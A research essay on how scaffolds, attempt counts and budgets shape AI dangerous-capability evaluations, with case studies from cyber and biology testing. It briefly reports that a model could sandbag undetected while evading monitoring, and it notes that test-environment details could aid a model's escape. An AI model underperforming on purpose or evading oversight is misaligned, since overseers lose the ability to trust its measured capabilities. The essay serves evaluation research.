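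In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. It had developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI said both models used the same research harness. Using the same harness makes the comparison fairer, because better software can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show how many exploits GPT-5.6 Sol could have developed with a scaffold designed for it. Starace's experiment showed that a scaffold design can suit one model and hold back another, so part of the gap could come from the harness fitting the newer model better.

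Irregular, an outside security company, came closer to the best-available standard. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives "best-harness success rates" for its FrontierCyber tests, meaning the rate that the strongest-performing scaffold achieved. "Best" covers only the scaffolds Irregular ran. The rates were low, though each success meant compromising a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions.

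Readers also need to know which system produced a score. Anthropic's coding results for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied (2026). In 20.9% of the trials on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through after a safety refusal. This is a reasonable way to measure the product, since customers would get the same substitution. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the substitution could hide part of what Fable 5 can do, and someone who stole the weights wouldn't face it.

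AISI avoided this problem when it tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the models' cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't reflect performance with them on.

The marks in the next table apply only to the detail named in each row.

| Document and test | Detail | What it discloses | Mark |
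|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card | Reasoning effort | Curves across several levels | Stated |
| Bot Mutiny on GPT-6 Cyber's Linux tests | Scaffold | "Same research harness" for both models | Partly stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 card | Token budget in one section | Unlimited, after a correction | Stated |
| Digital Applied on Claude Fable 5's coding tests | Attempts and effort | Average of five trials at maximum effort | Stated |
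| Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol cyber tests | Choice among scaffolds | "Best-harness success rates" | Stated |
| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra cyber tests | Safeguards during the test | Disabled | Stated |

Irregular's "best" refers to scaffolds, but superlatives in developers' documents can refer to models instead. xAI credits Grok 4.20 with "state-of-the-art performance" on academic and industry benchmarks. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that they show "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". Neither phrase implies that the testers used the best scaffold.

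Rankings across companies are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's September card includes ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on the same test. The two companies' scores can be compared only if the companies used similar scaffolds and budgets.

A system card can also need changes after release because the software around the model has changed. Later in the month it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added to the model's system card an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents powered by that model. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while the earlier ones stayed in use in Codex, its coding agent, and it labelled the two sets the July and August releases. Scaffolds could be labelled by date in the same way.

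### When the tests become too easy

Details about the scaffold matter less once models get nearly everything right on a test, because a test that easy can't rule out dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become this easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* explains that Anthropic based its finding about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so posed very little risk of automating research and development.

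The survey addressed later scaffold gain by looking three months ahead and allowing for "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". The respondents presumably also knew what the model could do with the company's own tools, which may be better than the scaffold in a formal test. But there were only 16 respondents, all employees with a stake in the answer, and each could have read "modest" differently. An outsider also can't repeat the survey with a better scaffold, as they could with a set of tasks.

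Anthropic's August report had the same difficulty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests were saturated. Anthropic turned to evidence from its own work. Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products, and the company judged that its research was significantly faster as a result but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For this threat, such evidence has the advantage of covering whatever scaffolds the staff actually use. But it is hard to turn into a safety margin, because nobody can say how many points separate "significantly faster" from "twice as fast".

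The Next Web also reports that Anthropic reworded two thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. A rule-out claim can therefore change while the model, the scaffold and the score stay the same, so readers comparing two reports need to check the threshold's definition as well as the details of the test.

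### The complaint that tests are too weak

Critics suspect companies of testing weaker versions of their models than they could. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked techniques including best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the best one counts. Anthropic judged that the shortfall posed little risk.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of a success, as the pass@k example showed. Anthropic's judgement could still have been right if its models were far enough below the thresholds, but to check this, an outsider would need to know both how far below they were and how much extra attempts were likely to improve the results. Readers learned of the problem because Anthropic reviewed its own work and published what it found. A company that had done neither would have looked better, so a report that discloses no such problem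 is hard to interpret.

Apollo Research, an evaluation group, calls the general problem the "evals gap". Models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed when testers elicit their abilities better. The largest similar count is of academic papers. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a research database, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that evaluated such models.

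Across 12,668 of these papers, the median gap between the tested model and the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was somewhat larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

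That figure depends on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date, so the researchers had to estimate many of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the original figure. This smaller figure may not be right for the other papers either, because researchers who record their dates may also choose their models more carefully.

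The index gap measures the academics' choice of models, not scaffolds. Gringras and Salahshoor treated missing information about scaffolds, tools and reasoning settings as a separate problem. For example, 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In an illustration they worked through, the effects of weaker settings multiply together and leave about 12% of a leading system's performance. A weaker scaffold alone leaves 53%, but, as they point out, the comparison behind that number also switches to an older model. The comparison therefore can't show how much the scaffold contributed.

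All this is only indirect evidence about AI companies. Much of what the audit measured was the use of older models, which doesn't apply to a company testing its own new model before release. A company can also run more attempts and use versions that rarely refuse, while academics often have only public access and publish slowly. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, where researchers had little reason to imitate an attacker. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that a weak test can still reach the right answer.

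The two researchers note that AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over the index's past two releases. The index covers far more than scaffolds, so the decline doesn't show that disclosure about elicitation fell by the same amount.

### Reasons for withholding details

Companies have some good reasons to withhold some information. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that could directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It gave nearly the same reasons for redactions in its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

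Anthropic was explaining redactions in general, but its reasons apply well to scaffolds. A set of prompts and tools that reliably gets a model to break into computers would be useful to criminals. A company that has spent months building a better coding scaffold won't want to share it with competitors. A full description of a test environment might also help someone attack it or help a model escape from it.

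These arguments are much weaker for a version label, a date, a token budget or the number of attempts. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test allowed 12 attempts. Developers have already published several such figures, which suggests they don't consider them dangerous. A comparison between scaffolds is a harder case because it could reveal how far ahead a private scaffold is. But a company could still publish the difference in scores without describing how the better scaffold works.

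Outside reviewers can see material withheld from the public. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer with that access could judge a scaffold's strength without the company having to publish it. Such reviews don't happen automatically, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

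### Astra and the claim that needed no best scaffold

These details matter most when a developer makes a rule-out claim, which says that a model lacks a dangerous capability. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 card that its new models did not reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its framework. The models could find vulnerabilities and write parts of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests they could not complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help. The reliability of this claim depends on the scaffold used in the tests. For instance, if the scaffold did not keep a record of earlier steps in a long attack, the models might have failed because of a flaw that a better scaffold would fix.

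Four weeks later, however, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and on internal tests from "the past few days", which it called preliminary.

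The announcement doesn't mention a scaffold. The decision didn't depend on having the best one, because a better scaffold could only have made the danger harder to rule out.

OpenAI acted without waiting for a final score. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all its use as an agent, including in training and testing. If the decision was too cautious, the downside was delay and restricted access. OpenAI later planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, so other defenders had to wait. When OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, it called the model its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. One working scaffold is also enough to support that stronger claim.

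OpenAI rated its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). It also found that Sol, unlike Astra, was below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore still had to rule out Critical capabilities in areas other than cybersecurity, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for High and Critical biological capabilities. A weak scaffold could have made the lower ratings wrong, but it would not have affected the cybersecurity rating, because Critical is already the highest level.

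Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but wasn't confident. He worried that they might be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and a better scaffold wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

Some biology tests leave much more room than others for a scaffold to help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results will support the hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In a test by Sequitur Research, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design a two-stage check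 of its findings. Each Bio-Probe estimate needs little more than a good prompt, but the long laboratory task gives a scaffold many chances to catch a mistake or lose track of the work.

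## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers measure how much a scaffold matters by giving the same model the same tasks under different scaffolds. The comparisons below use harmless tasks, such as answering research questions and repairing software. They can show how much a test with a poor scaffold may understate a model's abilities, but the size of the difference in scores won't carry over directly to tests of hacking or weapons work.

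### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace registered the design and predictions of the GAIA experiment before collecting any data. The experiment compared the ReAct loop, the planner-actor-rater design and a third scaffold called planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each scaffold ran with five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's large, medium and small models), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Starace planned three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, for a total of 6,255 runs across all scaffolds and models.

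Of these runs, 5,907 finished and 348 failed. All the failures involved Claude models, and 314 came from the fault in Anthropic's interface. Starace therefore analysed the data in three ways. The first counted every failed run as a wrong answer, the second left out the 314 runs hit by the fault, and the third kept only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had finished at least once. The first and third gave nearly the same results.

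At Level 2, Opus's gain from the planner-actor-rater design depends heavily on how the faulty runs are counted. Opus was right in 180 of 258 runs with this design, and the fault affected another 43. Its accuracy was 69.8% if those 43 count as wrong and 83.7% if they are left out. With ReAct it scored 55.8% either way, so the gain was 14 or 28 points. The higher figure may be too high because the fault tended to occur after the software had cut old web addresses from a long conversation, and hard questions probably produce more long conversations. If Opus would have got all 43 right without the fault, the gain would have been 31 points, so the effect in this sample was between 14 and 31 points.

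The table shows accuracy at Level 2 without the faulty runs. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap between the two planning designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
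| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

GPT-5.5's scores differed across scaffolds by only 6 points at Level 2 and 4 points at Level 1. These differences may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between each pair of scaffolds includes zero.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Without the faulty runs, this held for the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all, and Starace rejected the prediction. The easier Level 1 questions may have left Opus little room to improve, since it got more than 80% of them right with every scaffold.

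The rejection depends heavily on the results with ReAct, whose tools differed from those of the other two designs. Between the two planning designs, which had identical tools, the Level 2 gap was 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, close to what Starace had predicted. Much of Opus's 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than the planning or rating. Even so, a tester who had used only ReAct would have badly underestimated Opus. The experiment doesn't establish that stronger models gain more from elaborate control loops, but the choice of loop can still affect a strong model's score, since Gemini's scores with the two planning designs were 11 points apart.

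To save money, Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, contrary to the registered plan. Tests for dangerous capabilities would normally leave it on. A model that reasons at length may do some of the planning and checking itself, so the scaffold's effects could be smaller in those tests.

### Commercial scaffolds against simpler ones

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did so in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data.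 A company that uses one general scaffold to test for hacking, laboratory planning and AI research may therefore understate its model's abilities in all three.

The highest-scoring scaffold isn't always the right choice. Kapoor and colleagues found that the official scaffold for a test of airline customer service contained examples from the test itself, and they dropped its results. A tester who looked only at scores might have picked that scaffold as the best.

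Benchmark-specific scaffolds can also become outdated quickly, as the leaderboard's team learned from CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and got 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Correcting grading errors and dropping a task that nobody could reproduce any more raised this to 95%. Yet the slightly older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic might have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. Since Claude Code was already available when the team first tested Opus 4.5, most of the 36-point gap between the first two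 scores was probably due to under-elicitation.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial coding agents with METR's default scaffolds, using the same models, and found no statistically significant difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimated it repeatedly from random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with OpenAI's Codex than with Triframe, a METR scaffold that rates several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5% of them.

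Claude Code initially had a budget of 8 million tokens per run. Raising it to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result, so the budget probably wasn't limiting performance. METR also noticed that GPT-5 with Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there, and that Opus with Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even though the solution was poor. People mostly use these products interactively. METR thought small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately.

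The CORE-Bench and METR results are compatible because they used different tasks and baselines. A scaffold written for older models may have many instructions that could get in a newer model's way, while a plain loop has few. In a dangerous-capability test, a simple scaffold therefore isn't necessarily weak, and a popular product isn't necessarily the best choice for an agent working alone. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. A tester can't know which kind of scaffold will work better without trying both.

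### A better scaffold or a lucky run

Most of these comparisons lack a basic control, a repeat run of the same model with the same scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) includes one. Liu and Han tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

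On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did repeating the run with nothing changed. Liu and Han compared each pair of scaffolds on a set of 445 tasks, using four of the models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

Scores still differed a lot for a few pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. OpenCode probably did worse with Qwen because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. Faulty connections between scaffold and test can lower scores far more. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection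 to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Small tests make good scaffolds hard to recognise. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, but that was 4 of 15 tasks, and noise could shift the score from a single run by about 13 points. A company with a few dozen cyberattack tasks might report in good faith that two scaffolds performed about the same when one was 12 points better. If the company's safety margin is smaller than the difference it could have missed, the comparison gives little support to a rule-out claim.

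### Rankings and absolute scores

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested whether a small selection of a benchmark's tasks could predict an agent's result on the whole benchmark. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. To test predictions for new scaffolds, Ndzomga left out one scaffold at a time and predicted the results of the agents that used it. The predicted ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect. Scores were harder to predict, and the best methods explained 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when only a single agent was left out.

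This is somewhat reassuring for people who run leaderboards, but a company deciding on safeguards needs to know whether its model is below a threshold, which it can't learn from the model's rank. Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable where absolute capability claims are needed. The rankings also compared complete agents, each a model with its scaffold, so they don't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

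Changing the scaffold often changes which model scores higher. In Starace's experiment, GPT-5.5 was 21 points ahead of Opus at Level 2 with ReAct, but 6 points behind it with the planner-actor-rater design once the faulty runs were removed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that, on Terminal-Bench, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands scaffold but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

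Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how closely the rankings of the same models agree between two scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for web browsing to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

Adding tasks does little to fix the problem. In the statistical model that Hardy and colleagues use, the reliability of a ranking of models tested on n tasks with k scaffolds is

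R = V / (V + T/n + H/k + E/(nk)).

V is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, T is the variation in how well particular models suit particular tasks, H is the variation in how well they suit particular scaffolds, and E is everything else. As the number of tasks (n) grows, T/n and E/(nk) shrink towards zero, but H/k stays the same because it depends only on H and the number of scaffolds (k). If H equals V, a test with one scaffold cannot have a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks it has, while four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. In the leaderboard's data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by no more than about 0.10. Hardy and colleagues add that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. For a rule-out claim, spending money on a second scaffold may therefore do more good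 than spending it on more tasks.

### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

Another kind of safety benchmark measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it flatters users or shows social bias. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four of these benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety scores by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

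The exception was a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question among several copies of the model and then combines their answers. It lowered scores by 7.3 points. When it split up multiple-choice questions, most copies never saw the answer options and treated the questions as open-ended, so the scaffold changed the test as well as the model's working conditions. Gringras found that the same change in format could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points without any scaffold.

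The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the flattery benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 look 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 look 18.8 points better.

The small average effects are weak evidence about how much scaffolds matter in tests for dangerous capabilities. Answering a question about bias takes one step, so a scaffold has few opportunities to help, while breaking into a network takes many steps. The more useful lesson is that a scaffold can alter a task without the tester noticing. If it drops part of the instructions for a long laboratory task, the model may fail because it never received that part.

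### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

Developers train models to plan, check their work and handle long tasks without help. If models take over what scaffolds used to do, the choice of scaffold should matter less. This happened with one function, the context resets, which the Anthropic engineer removed because Opus 4.5 no longer needed them.

Software repair provides the best evidence. On 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% with the tiny mini-SWE-agent, 93.4% with OpenCode and 95.1% with Claude Code. Scores that high leave little room for any scaffold to help, but Opus 5.5 also solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks with each scaffold. Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model. The scores didn't improve significantly, although token use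 nearly doubled, so the gains seem to have levelled off, at least for that model and scaffold.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across a wider range of work. It tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, many of them office work, and gave partial credit for each completed part. Models with higher average scores varied less from scaffold to scaffold (a correlation of −0.76). But the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average, and by 13.5 for GLM-5.3. Full completion is probably a better guide to danger than partial credit, since an attacker who completes 80% of the steps of a break-in may gain nothing.

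The CORE-Bench results suggest the opposite, since Claude Code nearly doubled the score of the newer Opus and lowered that of the older one. So does the gap of up to 28 points on GAIA, which is about as large as the one Pimpale and colleagues found between low and high elicitation of the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training may even create a new kind of dependence, where a model that needs less help from its scaffold still does badly with an unfamiliar one. Thangarajah and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, found that models fine-tuned on records of work done in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

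The choice of scaffold now seems to make little difference for the strongest models on software repair, which developers train their models heavily to do. There is much less reason to expect such small differences in laboratory planning or attacks on real networks. All these experiments also compare scaffolds that already exist. If three scaffolds give the same score because they all lack a tool the task requires, a fourth that has it could still raise the score substantially.

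### Can one scaffold be best for every model?

None of the scaffolds in these experiments was best for every model. In Harness-Bench, six of the seven scaffolds had the highest average score with at least one model. But many of these wins were too small to matter. When Yao and colleagues chose a scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested it on others, average scores differed by no more than 0.14 points from those with one good scaffold for all models. The share of fully completed tasks rose by about 2.6 percentage points.

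Some scaffold improvements help many models. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that improves scaffolds automatically. It started from little more than a command line and produced a scaffold that reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with models from other families. Most of the gain came from tools, memory and the software between the model and its tools, while the system prompt alone contributed nothing.

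The larger risk is pairing a model with a scaffold that suits it poorly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 on Harness-Bench with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose, although Goose was the best scaffold for two other models. How well a scaffold suits a model can also depend on the task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that, with Codex, the Kimi model did worse than its baseline on software repair but better on another benchmark.

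A company therefore can't use results from an earlier model to show that its scaffold is the best for a new one. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. If the company wants to rule out a dangerous capability, the alternative should have different tools as well as a different loop, because the largest gap on GAIA appeared where both differed. The company should also run each scaffold more than once, or it may mistake a lucky run for a better scaffold.

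## Earlier results overtaken by later scaffolds

Comparing scaffolds side by side shows how much a score depends on the scaffold. To learn how much later scaffolds can raise a published score, researchers have to try to beat it with the same model. A few have tried to beat published scores, mostly on hacking tests, but they rarely changed only the scaffold, so their headline figures often include the effects of a newer model, more attempts or a different selection of tasks.

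### Two hacking benchmarks in 2024

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, some of which require a model to find and exploit memory errors in small programs. Meta's researchers concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, showed that the design of the test had held the models back. Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an answer worked. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt and make up to 20 attempts.

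On the buffer-overflow tests, which involve writing past the end of a memory area, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% in Meta's paper to 100% with the Naptime scaffold. Extra attempts account for only a small part of the increase. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt and 20% with twenty. With Naptime, it scored 71% on a single attempt.

Glazunov and Brand's second result, a rise from 24% to 76% on harder memory-corruption tests, is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo got the 76%, but it had scored only 16% in Meta's paper, so the 24% presumably came from another model. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which raised scores even with Meta's prompt. Some of the test programs also had an easy, unintended solution. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12% with Meta's prompt, 26% once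 the detector was added, and 55% with Naptime and twenty attempts.

The detector accounted for 14 points of that 43-point rise. Starting from 26%, Naptime with a single attempt and twenty attempts without Naptime each reached 32%, a gain of 6 points. Naptime with twenty attempts added 29 points. A tester who tried the two improvements only separately would have concluded that neither helped much.

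Meta's prompt didn't say that the buffer-overflow tasks required exploiting a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to say so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72% with Naptime.

The other well-known case is InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 high-school-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. In the original 2023 paper, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, or 29%. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), working with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

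The tests that produced the 29% and 95% results differed in almost every way. Turtayev and colleagues used GPT-4o to act and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to plan. They allowed five attempts per puzzle and excluded 15 puzzles, mostly because these needed internet resources that no longer existed. Nobody reran Gemini 1.0 with the new scaffold, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown.

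Their own baselines give a much better comparison because they use the same model and puzzles. With a design close to the original one, GPT-4o solved 30% of the remaining 85 puzzles in one attempt and 50% in ten. With the new scaffold, and GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 92% in five attempts, though each attempt could run for 30 turns instead of 10. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, put the time spent on elicitation at five weeks.

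The new scaffold was a simple one that used the ReAct loop, a planning step, more preinstalled tools and a feature that makes the model answer in a format software can read. When Turtayev and colleagues removed this last feature, the model solved eight fewer puzzles, the largest drop from any scaffold change they tested. It solved four fewer when they cut the turns back to 10, so the longer runs explain little of the gain.

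The agent may score below 92% on new puzzles. The team refined the scaffold by watching how agents did on the benchmark, and installed packages that the model had tried to use. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute avoids this by tuning and testing on separate tasks. GPT-4o may also have seen some answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. They thought these seven were probably easy, but couldn't rule out contamination. Memorised answers would also have helped the old scaffold, so they probably don't explain most of the difference.

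These scores are now out of date. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tests, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Both models also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had finished it. Meta's judgement about the models of 2024 may still have been right, because a much higher score doesn't necessarily overturn a decision based on a lower one. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers.

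### Inviting outsiders to compete

Both re-tests came from teams that happened to take an interest in a published result. Petrov and Volkov tried to find missed capabilities more systematically, by having outside teams compete to get the best performance from AI models. They held the first contest in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles, and the prize pool was $7,500.

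Palisade chose 20 puzzles and expected its own agent, an updated version of the InterCode-CTF scaffold, to solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Better scaffolds don't explain the whole difference, because Palisade's agent solved 14. Four of the nine extra solutions therefore reflect Palisade's overestimate of how hard the puzzles were. The other five could come from better scaffolds, different models or both. One of the agents that solved 19 was Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's models, whereas Palisade had built its older agent around OpenAI's.

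The top agents took very different amounts of work to develop. The team behind CAI spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while another competitor spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds. Palisade's Claude Code entry was the standard product with a prompt for hacking puzzles. All three agents solved 19 puzzles, but the puzzles were too easy to show what difference the extra development time made.

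In a second contest a week later, CAI solved 20 of 62 puzzles, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5 and its older agent solved 2. About two thirds of the puzzles required the agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade hadn't designed its software for that. A tester who had picked Claude Code based on the first contest would have badly underestimated what the best available scaffold could do in the second.

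Contests like these are cheap and don't rely on one team's ideas, but the people with the strongest scaffolds may stay away. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that work on AI for hacking, and none took part, although the team behind CAI came forward on its own. A company would also have to give outsiders access to a model before release, which is easier to arrange for hacking puzzles than for weapons research.

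### GPT-5 in a commercial platform

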